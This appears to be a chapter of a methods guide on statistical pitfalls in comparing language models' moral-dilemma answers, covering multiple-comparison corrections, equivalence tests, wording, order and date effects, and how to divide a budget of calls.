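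*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) used McNemar's test to compare ten ways of prompting four models on moral questions with agreed answers. Some prompts were expensive, so the researchers ran them on only 50 to 100 items from one dataset, compared with 850 to 1,700 for the others. Each test used only the items that both prompts had covered. The researchers then converted each model's p-value to a z-score and combined the four scores by Stouffer's method, which divides their sum by √4.

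This method gives each model equal weight regardless of how many items it answered, but it assumes that the four scores are independent. They may be correlated if models react similarly to the same items. If the correlation between scores were 0.3, the combined score's standard deviation would be 1.38 times what the method assumes, and significant results would be too common. Thomas and colleagues also generated only one reply per item, at temperature 0, and they note that their intervals leave out variation between generations.

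### Many pairs

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were identical, tests at the 5% level would produce two or three significant pairs on average. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.05/45, or 0.0011, for every pair. Holm's correction gives the same protection against false positives but detects more real differences:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on.
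3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. That pair and all the remaining ones are not significant.

Holm's method remains valid when the tests are related, as they are here because each model appears in nine pairs.

The four models in Himmelreich's study answered Yes to the original footbridge wording 0, 7, 2 and 5 times in 100. Only one of the six pairs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (0 and 7), has an exact p-value below 0.05. That p-value, 0.014, is above Holm's first threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083, so no pair is significant after correction. The chi-square test of the same counts gave p ≈ 0.035, so an omnibus test can be significant even when no pair is.

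In a newer study, Bolzoni and Capraro could test for a gender gap in 13 combinations of model and type of violence, and 11 of the gaps were significant without correction. With Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, the torture gaps for Gemini 3.1 Pro (p = 0.035) and Claude Fable 5 (p = 0.022) would no longer be significant, leaving nine.

Researchers can reduce the number of tests by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. For example, comparing nine models with one reference model takes nine tests instead of 45.

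### Six models compared

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* is best known for its results on group discussion, but it also compared its six models when each answered alone. This baseline presented 32 personal dilemmas, in which someone directly harms one person to benefit others, ten times each. The models rated how acceptable the harmful act was on a scale from 1 to 7.

The analysis used an ordinal mixed model, a version of the mixed logistic model for ratings. It estimates how much the language models differ in their log-odds of giving a higher rating, with a random baseline for each dilemma. Relative to GPT-4.1, the estimates are 0.42 for Qwen3, 0.45 for Llama 3.3, 0.51 for Qwen2.5, 1.03 for Gemma 3 and 2.13 for QwQ. The last figure means that QwQ's odds of exceeding any given point on the scale were about 8.4 times GPT-4.1's.

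The odds ratio of 8.4 between QwQ and GPT-4.1 corresponds to a gap of only 0.9 points in their average ratings (3.56 and 2.66). Both averages are below 4, the scale's midpoint, so even QwQ, the most utilitarian of the six models, rated the harmful acts as somewhat unacceptable on average.

Of the 15 pairs of models, 12 differed significantly after correction (p < 0.0001), all except the three pairs among Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* labels its p-values as Holm-adjusted and reports 0.90, 0.97 and 1.00 for these three pairs, but Holm's method would give about 0.89 for each. The reported values fit Tukey's method, another correction for comparing all pairs. Both methods lead to the same conclusions.

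The number of ratings is also unclear. Ten presentations of 32 dilemmas would make 320 ratings per model, but the published standard errors (about 0.085) are small enough to require more than 800. According to the main text, each trial was repeated three times, which would make 960 ratings and be consistent with those standard errors.

A more serious limitation is that the analysis appears to assume the gap between two models is the same on every dilemma. If the gap instead varied between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the standard errors with 32 dilemmas would rise from about 0.085 to about 0.20. QwQ's lead over GPT-4.1 would still be almost 11 standard errors, but GPT-4.1's differences from Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 would fall to between 2.1 and 2.6 standard errors and would no longer be significant after Holm's correction. The evidence that QwQ is the most utilitarian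 of the six is therefore much stronger than the evidence that GPT-4.1 is the least.

### Uncertain rankings

A ranking doesn't show how close the models' estimates are. Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 rank third, fourth and fifth. To measure how uncertain this order is, a researcher can repeatedly draw a value for each model from a normal distribution, with the model's estimate as the mean and its standard error as the standard deviation, and rank the models each time. Even with the published standard errors, these three would keep their published order only about 42% of the time.

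Reporting a range of ranks for each model is more informative. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly above it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly below it. With the published results, the three middle models each range from third to fifth and GPT-4.1 is sixth, but with the larger standard errors above, GPT-4.1 could be anywhere from third to sixth.

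### When an effect is significant in only one model

Some questions concern the size of an effect in different models, such as whether the victim's gender affects one model's answers more than another's. A common mistake is to test the effect separately in each model and conclude that the models differ because only one result is significant.

*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) uses p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 to show that two results can differ greatly in significance without differing significantly from each other. Most researchers would dismiss the first result and consider the second strong evidence, but their z-scores are 1.28 and 2.81. If the two experiments have equal standard errors, their effects differ by only 1.53/√2, or 1.1 standard errors of the difference (p ≈ 0.28). *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 papers from leading journals and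 found that 79 inferred a difference between effects by comparing their significance levels, while 78 correctly tested the difference itself.

The correct test divides the difference between the two effects by its own standard error:

z = (effect_A − effect_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

In the abuse scenario, Claude Fable 5's gender gap was significant (p < 0.001) and Mistral Small 4's was not (p = 0.125), but these p-values don't establish that Fable is more biased. Mistral's gap was 0.39 points larger than Fable's, with a standard error of 0.43 for the difference (z = 0.9), so we can't tell from these data which model has the larger gap.

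The same mistake can arise within one model. Bolzoni and Capraro contrast Grok 4.1 Fast, whose gap was significant for abuse but not for torture, with Mistral, whose gap was significant for torture but not for abuse. Grok's gap was 1.64 points larger for abuse than for torture (z = 4.4). Mistral's gaps of 1.36 for torture and 0.66 for abuse differ by only 1.3 standard errors, so that difference may be chance. The data still support a contrast between the two models, because their patterns differ by 3.6 standard errors.

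Bolzoni and Capraro don't test for differences between models. Their main conclusion is that gender gaps vary greatly between models, and it doesn't depend on borderline results. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap for abuse exceeds Fable's by about 30 standard errors. These standard errors cover only variation between runs, since each of the four versions had a single wording.

Three models showed no gap, but a different question might still reveal one. DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 in every run, Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered 1 in every run, and a model that already gives the highest rating for a woman can't give a higher one for a man. The same problem affects percentages. If changing the victim raises one model's Yes rate from 50% to 60% and another's from 95% to 99%, the first model has the larger effect in percentage points (10 against 4), but the second has the larger odds ratio (5.2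 against 1.5). A claim that one model is more sensitive than another is safest when it holds on both measures.

Refusals can change the size of an effect even more. Fable refused 16 of the 50 requests about abusing a woman and none about abusing a man. The analysis left these refusals out. If each had counted as a 1, the strongest disagreement, Fable's gap would have been 1.48 points instead of 0.27.

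### Claims that models agree

A non-significant difference does not show that two models are the same, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether any difference is too small to matter. They choose a margin in advance, the largest difference they would consider negligible, and test the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. The most common version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus and plus the margin.

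Himmelreich concludes that all four models converge on utilitarian answers to the trolley problem once the prompt's confounds are removed. On the neutral wording, the largest difference is between o3-mini, which replied Yes in 100 of 100 runs, and o3, which did so in 97. The 90% interval for this difference, based on the Wilson method, runs from −0.2 to 7.3 points. The models are therefore equivalent within 10 points on this wording, but the study is too small to show equivalence within 5. The other pairs differ by less and also meet the 10-point margin. Holm's correction isn't needed, because the claim that all the models agree requires every pair to pass.

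Choosing the margin means judging how large a difference matters, and researchers have to do this before they see the data. Otherwise they could always pick a margin just wide enough to call the models equivalent. For a medical advice system, even a difference of one percentage point might be too large.

The baseline comparison of six models gives stronger evidence of similarity. Among Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the largest difference is 0.087 in log-odds, with a 90% interval of −0.05 to 0.22. All three pairs fit within a margin of 0.25 (an odds ratio of about 1.3). The narrow intervals support the claim of similarity, not the p-values near 1, but the intervals rely on the same assumption of a constant gap across dilemmas.

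Claims that two effects are similar need the same check. Bolzoni and Capraro describe GPT-5.5's gender gap as similarly large for abuse (5.06 points) and torture (4.22). The difference of 0.84 has a 90% interval of about 0.35 to 1.33. The interval extends past 1, so the gaps can't be called equivalent within one scale point, and it excludes 0, so they differ significantly.

Two models with equivalent averages can still give different answers, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. A claim about agreement on individual dilemmas therefore needs a per-dilemma measure, such as the share of dilemmas on which the two models' verdicts match.

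## Changes of wording, answer order and date

GPT-4o-mini answered Yes, that the user should pull the lever, in 992 of 1,000 runs of the original trolley prompt, and o3-mini did so in all 1,000. Himmelreich then asked each model 100 times, "Should I NOT pull the lever?", with the options "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever". O3-mini chose to pull the lever every time, but GPT-4o-mini answered "Yes, don't pull the lever" 91 times. Only o3-mini, then, seems to have a settled view that the user should pull the lever. More runs of the original prompt could not have revealed this difference, because the wording was the same in all of them.

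### Eleven wordings

The negated question was part of Himmelreich's second experiment, which he ran on 14 March 2026 with 100 runs per model for each of the eleven wordings below. The first table gives the number of runs that favoured pulling the lever, with the number of non-answers, if any, in brackets.

| Trolley wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: names the problem and asks "Should I pull the lever?" | 14 (69) | 100 | 100 | 86 (14) |
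| Original, with "No or Yes" | 14 (72) | 88 | 100 | 94 (6) |
| Described: spells out the scenario, then asks "Should I" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 (6) |
| Described, with "No or Yes" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 (2) |
| Neutral: "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 (2) |
| "Should you pull the lever?" | 38 (3) | 100 | 100 | 96 (4) |
| Negated: "Should I NOT pull the lever?" | 55 (44) | 9 | 100 | 89 (11) |

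The second table gives the runs that favoured pushing the man.

| Footbridge wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 (3) | 7 | 2 (86) | 5 (55) |
| Original, with "No or Yes" | 0 | 0 | 2 (52) | 6 (28) |
| Described | 0 | 0 | 71 | 43 (30) |
| Neutral | 0 | 92 | 53 | 9 (3) |

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low trolley rate to refusals, which he thinks the advisory question "Should I" triggers. His own data fit this explanation poorly. The described prompt also asks "Should I pull the lever?", yet GPT-4o always answered Yes to it. Changing the question to "Should you" removed nearly all the non-answers, but the model then answered No 59 times and Yes only 38 times. Yes made up 39% of the replies that made a choice, close to the 45% (14 of 31) under the original wording. GPT-4o therefore probably wouldn't have given a majority of utilitarian answers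 even without the refusals. Another possible reason for the low rate is that the original prompt doesn't specify which version of the trolley problem it means, and some of GPT-4o's non-answers were requests for this information.

The full description raised o3-mini's share of Yes replies on the footbridge dilemma from 2% to 71%, both by ending its refusals and by changing its answers. Among replies containing a choice, the share of Yes rose from 2 of 14 to 71 of 100, far more than chance would explain (p < 0.001).

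### A model that says Yes to opposite questions

A pair of opposite questions can separate a model's view from its attraction to a particular answer word. Huang does this with two sums. Let p₊ be the share of utilitarian answers when Yes is the utilitarian answer, and p₋ the share when No is. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and pull = p₊ − p₋

Stance and pull both range from −1 to 1. For o3-mini on the trolley problem, p₊ and p₋ are both 1, so its stance is 1 and its pull is 0. For GPT-4o-mini, p₊ is 1 and p₋ is 0.09, so its stance is 0.09 and its pull towards Yes is 0.91. GPT-4o-mini endorsed pulling the lever in 99% of 1,000 runs, but by the stance measure it has almost no preference about doing so.

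The estimate is rough because the negated prompt also contains a "NOT" that a small model may miss. GPT-4o-mini also doesn't always answer Yes. It answered No to "Should I push" in at least 93 of 100 runs under three footbridge wordings. This fits a pattern in Huang's data, where the effect of the answer word disappears on dilemmas where a model has a clear preference and is strongest where it has almost none. A rate near 100% can therefore reflect either a strong preference or a weak one that the format pushes in one direction, and only testing a second wording can distinguish the two.

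### Answer order and labels

Changing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" did not affect GPT-4o's rate of Yes answers on the trolley dilemma but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 100% to 88% (p ≈ 0.0003). On the footbridge dilemma, the change affected refusals much more than Yes answers. O3-mini's refusals fell from 86 to 52 and its No answers rose from 12 to 46, while its Yes answers stayed at 2, so counting only Yes answers would have missed the effect.

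The direction of order effects varies between models and even between question formats, so no standard correction can work for every model. In Huang's yes/no questions, both Gemini models favoured the option printed first, and all the Claude models with sizeable order effects favoured the last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias in the study, a score of −0.91, of which −0.70 was for the word "no" and −0.21 for position. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini leaned towards the last option by 23 percentage points in yes/no questions, but towards the first by 16 points when it restated its view openly. Most other models in that study showed little effect.

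Researchers also disagree about whether such biases depend on an option's position or its label, such as "A". Didenko and colleagues review this dispute and conclude that presenting the options in every order is the only workable remedy for models that return text through an API. Telling a model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias.

Even fully balancing the answer order can leave a bias. Huang found that GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no overall yes/no bias with reasoning off, but it still favoured the affirmative option when the options were labelled A and B, with a pull of 0.42. Swapping the order of Yes and No can't reveal this tendency, because the affirmative option is always called Yes.

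### The Moral Machine study

If a dilemma's attributes are unevenly split between the answer labels, a model's preference for one label can look like a moral value. The Moral Machine is a set of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail, in which the groups at risk differ in number, age, species and other attributes. In 2024, Kazuhiro Takemoto gave thousands of these dilemmas to language models, which had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the attributes were unevenly split between the two cases. For example, "more people" fell under Case 1 in 6,256 scenarios and under Case 2 in 2,086. A model that always gave the same label would therefore have appeared to base its choices on the number of people.

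Some models' answers depended heavily on how the options were labelled. When Oh and Demberg renamed the cases "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

They then balanced the scenarios and tested 16 prompts that differed only in such details. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four models in this test:

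| Change to the prompt | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Different separator between instructions and scenarios | 11% |
| Scenarios swapped, labels in the usual order | 19% |
| Labels (A) and (B) instead of Case 1 and Case 2 | 20% |
| Case 2 listed before Case 1 | 37% |

The study sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so some of these changes are run-to-run variability, but it doesn't report how often decisions changed when the original prompt was repeated. A new separator changed only 11% of decisions, so this variability alone probably can't explain the 37%.

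Only 12.6% of the scenarios met the strict criterion of receiving the same decision under all 16 prompts. If each prompt had changed decisions at its observed rate, independently of the others, only about 2% would have met it, so the changes must have been concentrated in certain scenarios. Among scenarios that differed in only one attribute, the model was much more consistent about the number of people and about humans versus pets than about gender.

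Oh and Demberg conclude that the models are incapable of moral reasoning in these dilemmas, but the evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that preferences measured with one prompt format may not hold under another. To check that the models understood the task, they also used cases in which one option killed people and the other killed nobody. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with the usual labels, but only 79% of the time when (B) came before (A). Some of the changed decisions in the dilemmas may therefore reflect confusion about an odd format. The models are also old, although the biases Huang found in 2026 show that newer models have the same kind of problem.

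### The same prompt nine days later

The original trolley prompt was part of both of Himmelreich's experiments, which accidentally tested whether GPT-4o's answers depended on the date. The model answered Yes in 303 of 1,000 runs on 5 March and in 14 of 100 on 14 March. The API confirmed the same snapshot both times, and the settings were identical. The combined rate is 317/1,100, or 28.8%, so under the null hypothesis the difference of 16.3 points has a standard error of

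√(0.288 × 0.712 × (1/1,000 + 1/100)) = 4.75 points

This gives a z of 3.4 (p ≈ 0.0006). The Yes rate barely changed within the first session, so gradual drift during data collection doesn't explain the gap.

Most of the change was a rise in non-answers, from 49% to 69%. Among the replies that chose Yes or No, 59% (303 of 510) were Yes on the first date and 45% (14 of 31) on the second. With so few choices in the second session, the 95% interval for this drop runs from about −4 to 32 points (p ≈ 0.12), which is too wide to establish whether GPT-4o also became less utilitarian when it did choose.

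Himmelreich ran seven other combinations of model and dilemma on both dates, and none of their Yes rates changed significantly. The largest of these shifts was o3's fall from 10.2% to 5% on the footbridge dilemma (p ≈ 0.10). GPT-4o's drop on the trolley problem remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests (p ≈ 0.005). GPT-4o hardly changed on the footbridge dilemma, where it answered No in 96% of runs on the first date and 97% on the second. A small change to the system could produce this pattern, because it would most visibly affect a prompt where several answers were already about equally likely.

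### What may have changed

Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other serving software. OpenAI's API identifies the backend configuration behind each reply in a field called system_fingerprint, but he didn't record it. If the fingerprints had differed between the two dates, a backend change would have been the leading explanation, while identical fingerprints would have pointed to something the field doesn't cover. A session with several fingerprints would have been most useful, because comparing their Yes rates would separate the effect of the backend from that of the date. Such fields aren't always available. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) could find no build identifier to log for Claude Sonnet 5, because the API returned only the model name they had requested.

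The prompt may also change without the researcher's knowledge. Many models come with a template that adds text before the user's message, often including today's date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured the date's effect on six open models using tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. At temperature 0, with everything else fixed, rerunning the same date reproduced every reply exactly. Changing from one date in 2024–2026 to another switched a median of 6.6% of answers between correct and incorrect. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%.

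Overall accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 points, because most of the switches cancelled each other out. In a study of one dilemma, there are no other items to offset a switch. It isn't known whether a date in the prompt contributed to GPT-4o's shift. Himmelreich sent no system prompt, but a provider can add a date on its own servers. Researchers who run open models can avoid the problem by fixing the date in the template, though none of the 11 evaluation programs that Zahran and colleagues examined does this by default.

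A change in question order can also look like drift. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) collected two runs a day from several chatbots and changed the question order each day. For every model, scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The study attributes most of the extra day-to-day difference to the new order, because a day's news is unlikely to change a model's judgment of what a president did months or years earlier.

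### A rerun that matched

Answers don't always shift over time. In HarvestBench, a model drives two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without penalty or usually spend a little fuel to go round. Brazilek and colleagues tested nine models in July 2026 and retested two of them six weeks later with the same prompt and settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over the animal in 38.7% of encounters in July and 39.4% in the retest, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 17.8% and 19.0%. Both changes are smaller than the variation between three Gemini runs on a single day in July, which ranged from 38.7% to 45.1%.

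This is good evidence against large shifts but weaker evidence against small ones. Gemini's rate rose by 0.8 points, with a 95% margin of about 8 points if every encounter was independent. Encounters in the same game probably resemble each other, so the true margin is wider. Brazilek and colleagues accounted for this in their test by comparing the 30 games in each session instead of individual encounters (p = 0.82 for Gemini and 0.98 for Sonnet 5). The rerun would probably have detected a drop as large as GPT-4o's 16 points, but could easily have missed one of 5 points.

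Between the two dates, the researchers temporarily removed four bullet points about driving from the instructions. None of them mentions animals, although one says that the tractor flattens most things in its path for free. In August, with the shorter prompt, Gemini's rate was about 4% and Sonnet 5's about 3%. Someone who compared July with August without noticing the edit would have reported a large change in both models. The old rates returned when the researchers restored the text in September, so the prompt is by far the most likely cause of the change.

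Brazilek and colleagues then tried to find which sentence in Gemini's prompt caused the effect. Restoring any one of the four bullet points to the short prompt raised the rate only to between 5.5% and 8.3%. Adding irrelevant text of the same length gave 4.8%, so length wasn't the cause. Deleting the sentence about flattening things for free from the full prompt lowered the rate only to 31%. The effect seems to depend on the whole section, so testing one phrase at a time can miss a large wording effect.

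### Rewording and noise in everyday dilemmas

A model may answer a reworded prompt differently just because it is a new run. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tried to separate the effect of rewording from this run-to-run variation in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four models assign blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. Each model judged each original text three times, and its most common verdict served as the reference. Another model then rewrote the texts. Some rewrites were surface edits, such as an added sentence about the weather, and others retold the story from a different point of view.

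Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts. The study describes this as largely within a "noise floor" of 4% to 13%, the share of original texts on which a model's three runs were not unanimous. However, these percentages are not directly comparable, because three runs have more chances to disagree than a single new run has to differ from their majority. If a model gives one verdict 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, three runs will disagree in 14% of cases, but a fourth run will differ from their majority in only 6%.

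When two verdicts are in play, the expected share of changes from noise alone is between one-third and two-thirds of the published noise floor:

| Model | Published noise floor | Changes expected from noise | Surface edits | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
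| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

By this standard, surface edits had an effect beyond noise on at least three of the four models. Some edits may have changed more than they should have, since one reviewer noted unintended changes in 19 of 100 rewritten texts and another in 8. A simpler way to measure the noise would have been to run each original text a fourth time and count how often the new verdict differed from the reference.

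Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also rearranged the task. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5%. They conclude that such choices matter more than any other factor. But they tested these changes on a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. The sample had a smaller share of them, which makes the effect of rearranging the task look larger relative to that of rewriting the text.

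### Does inconsistency predict fragility?

A model's answers might be easier to change by rewording if they vary between runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on 200 of the texts by running each 15 times. They calculated the normalised entropy of runs 2 to 15 and compared the verdicts on the reworded texts with the verdict from run 1. Keeping run 1 separate prevents one unusual reply from raising both the entropy and the number of changes.

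Entropy predicted changes, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so it explains between 5% and 24% of the variance between texts. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of correlations, 0.37 to 0.71.

Run-to-run noise would produce a correlation between entropy and verdict changes even if rewording had no effect. With five possible verdicts, a normalised entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35 between two of them. Two runs of the same text would then disagree 45% of the time. The study's regression predicts that rewording changes 35% to 55% of verdicts at this entropy, so noise could account for most or all of these changes. At an entropy of 0.05, two runs would disagree only about 3% of the time, but the regression predicts changes in 15% to 25% of verdicts. The clearest evidence of a wording effect therefore comes from texts on which the model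 hardly varied between runs, and high consistency on one wording is poor evidence that the model would give the same verdict on another.

### Testing a wording effect

For one model and one dilemma, one can test for a wording effect by comparing two cells with an ordinary test, such as a chi-square or exact test. GPT-4o gave 14 Yes replies to one trolley wording and 100 to another, a difference large enough to be clear without a test. o3 gave 86 Yes replies under one answer order and 94 under the other, a difference that could still be due to chance.

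Studies with many dilemmas often count changed answers instead, which is a much less sensitive method. Suppose a model answers Yes with probability p₁ under one wording and p₂ under the other. One run of each will disagree with probability

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

If a model answers Yes with probability p₁ under one wording and p₂ under another, a run of one and a run of the other disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Two runs of the same wording disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) or 2p₂(1 − p₂). The first probability exceeds the average of the other two by (p₁ − p₂)², the squared difference between the Yes rates. If rewording lowers a model's Yes rate from 90% to 80%, the share of changed answers is 26%, compared with 25% from noise alone. Detecting that one-point difference would take thousands of pairs. Comparing the Yes rates directly, with 100 runs of each wording, would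 give a z of about 2.

A direct comparison across many dilemmas requires several runs of both wordings on each one:

1. Alternate the wordings within one session, so that a change in the system affects both equally.
2. Calculate the difference in Yes rates for each dilemma.
3. To check for a shift in one direction, average the differences and use the variation between dilemmas to calculate the standard error.
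4. To check for any effect, including shifts in opposite directions that cancel out, add up the squared differences. Then shuffle the wording labels among the runs of each dilemma several thousand times and count how often the total is at least as large.

The first step matters because the date can have as large an effect as the wording. Himmelreich collected all his wordings on 14 March, so comparing 14% with 100% is fair. If he had used the 30% from 5 March as the baseline, he would have changed the date as well as the wording.

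### When a new wording is a new question

A change of wording tests consistency only if someone with fixed views would have to give the same answer to both versions. Reversing "Yes or No" and changing the separator clearly meet this condition, but other changes are harder to classify.

"Should I pull the lever?" and "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" are different questions. If someone should do something, it is normally permissible, but many permissible actions are optional. A person could consistently say that pushing the man is allowed but that nobody ought to do it. GPT-4o-mini answered Yes 7% of the time to "Should I push" and 92% of the time when asked whether pushing is permissible. It may hold that position, or it may merely react to the phrase "morally permissible", and the counts don't show which. Himmelreich treats all his wordings as attempts to measure one disposition,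 but different answers to these two questions wouldn't be evidence against such a disposition.

A consistent model should say that an action is permissible at least as often as it says that the user should do it. O3 appears not to do this on the footbridge dilemma. It answered Yes 43% of the time to the described wording, which asks "Should I push", but only 9% of the time to the neutral wording, which asks whether pushing is permissible. However, the first prompt describes the scenario and the second only names it, so either the description or the question could have caused the difference. A fifth wording that described the scenario and then asked whether pushing was permissible would have separated these two explanations.

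Asking "Should you pull the lever?" changes who acts, and someone might reasonably think that a person may make such a decision but an AI system may not. Even approving and opposing aren't strict opposites, since an undecided person can answer No to both questions. Huang acknowledges that treating them as opposites is an assumption.

The largest effect of rewriting in the Reddit study is similarly hard to interpret. Retelling a story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, but those versions also used a different question and different labels. The original prompt mentioned the forum and offered verdicts such as "You're the Asshole", while the third-person version asked whether "the main person" was at fault. A model might be less likely to call someone an asshole than to say that the same person was at fault. To isolate the effect of the narration, van Nuenen and Sachdeva would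 have had to keep the question and labels the same in every version.

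## How many wordings, dilemmas, runs and models a study needs

Every study of dilemmas has to divide a limited number of calls among models, dilemmas, wordings and runs. Pfeffer and colleagues made 1,000 runs in each of four cells, and Himmelreich's second experiment had 100 runs in each of 44 cells. Researchers can use generalizability theory to choose between such designs, by estimating how much each source of variation contributes to the results and predicting how precise a different design would be.

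### Variance components

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972 for psychological and educational tests, where a score can depend on the marker and the task as well as on the person. Applied to dilemmas, it treats each reply (1 for Yes, 0 for anything else) as a sum:

reply = overall average + model + dilemma + wording + (model × dilemma) + (model × wording) + run

The model term is the distance between one model's average and the overall average. The model × dilemma term is an interaction, the extra shift that appears when a particular model meets a particular dilemma. The variance of each term is a variance component. Suppose a study gives every model the same D dilemmas, with W wordings of each dilemma and R runs of each wording. The components then affect a comparison of two models as follows:

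| Component | Meaning of a large value | Divided by | Adds error to the gap between two models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | Some dilemmas get more Yes replies from every model | D | No, it cancels |
| Wording | Some wordings raise every model's rate | D × W | No, it cancels |
| Model × dilemma | The gap between models changes with the dilemma | D | Yes |
| Model × wording | The gap changes with the wording | D × W | Yes |
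| Run | Identical requests get different replies | D × W × R | Yes |

The model component isn't an error here, because it reflects the differences that the study is trying to measure.

Himmelreich's trolley results for four models and six wordings (all except the negated one) can illustrate the estimation. The unit is squared percentage points.

1. **Run.** The average of p(1 − p) over the 24 cells, with a small correction for sample size, is 384.
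2. **Model × wording.** Subtract the model's average and the wording's average from each cell's rate, then add back the overall average. The variance of these remainders is 443. Run noise in a cell of 100 runs accounts for 384/100, or about 4, which leaves 440.
3. **Wording.** The variance of the six wording averages is 150. Each averages four models, so 443/4, or 111, comes from the interaction and run noise. This leaves 39.
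4. **Model.** The variance of the four model averages is 340. Subtracting 443/6, or 74, leaves 266.

The corresponding standard deviations are 20 points for runs, 21 for model × wording, 6 for wording and 16 for models. Researchers usually fit a mixed model instead of doing these subtractions. The mixed model gives the same results for a complete table like this one if no estimate is negative, and it can also handle missing cells.

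One unusual model can dominate such estimates. Without GPT-4o, the model × wording component falls from 440 to about 12. GPT-4o's answers depend heavily on the wording, while the other three models' answers hardly do, so the pooled figure does not describe any of the four.

Having too few levels is an even bigger problem. The footbridge dilemma shares four wordings with the trolley problem, so in principle the two are enough to estimate the model × dilemma variance component. The estimate is about −130, but a variance can't be negative. Software usually reports zero in such cases, but two dilemmas are too few to show how much the gaps between models vary from one dilemma to another.

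### Dividing a budget of calls

The error variance of the gap between models A and B is

Var(A − B) = 2 × [σ²(model × dilemma)/D + σ²(model × wording)/(DW) + σ²(run)/(DWR)]

The factor of 2 is there because both models contribute error. This extends the earlier formula for dilemmas and runs to include wordings.

For planning, suppose all three variance components are 400, a standard deviation of 20 points each. This is close to the trolley estimates for wordings and runs, but it is a guess for dilemmas. The table compares ways to divide 1,000 calls per model. Its last column concerns power, the probability that a study finds a significant difference when there is a real one of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or more if there are few dilemmas.

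| Dilemmas | Wordings of each | Runs of each | Standard error (points) | Gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500 | 28.3 | none possible |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 12.7 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.4 | 30 |
| 50 | 4 | 5 | 4.6 | 13 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 3.1 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |

A study with two dilemmas would not have 80% power for a claim about dilemmas in general, even if the gap were 100 points. One run on each of 1,000 dilemmas is the most precise design, because each new dilemma also adds a new wording and a new run.

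However, the last row assumes that each dilemma has its own phrasing. Researchers often use one template for every dilemma, such as "Is it morally permissible to…?", and a model may react to the template itself. This reaction adds another component, which shrinks only as the number of templates grows. If it has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error with one template is 14 points, even with 1,000 dilemmas. Spreading the same dilemmas over ten templates reduces the standard error to less than 5 points. Similarly, a study that collects all its data in one session can't average out a shift between dates, such as GPT-4o's 16-point drop.

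New dilemmas and wordings also take work to write and check, while another run costs almost nothing to prepare. The most efficient number of runs per wording is

R = √[σ²(run)/σ²(model × wording) × cost of a new wording/cost of a call]

With the trolley estimates, the best number of runs per wording is 9 if a new wording costs as much as 100 calls, and 93 if it costs as much as 10,000. Himmelreich's 100 runs per cell are therefore reasonable if a person writes each wording and the replies are a few words long. They are harder to justify if a program generates the wordings or a reasoning model uses thousands of tokens per reply.

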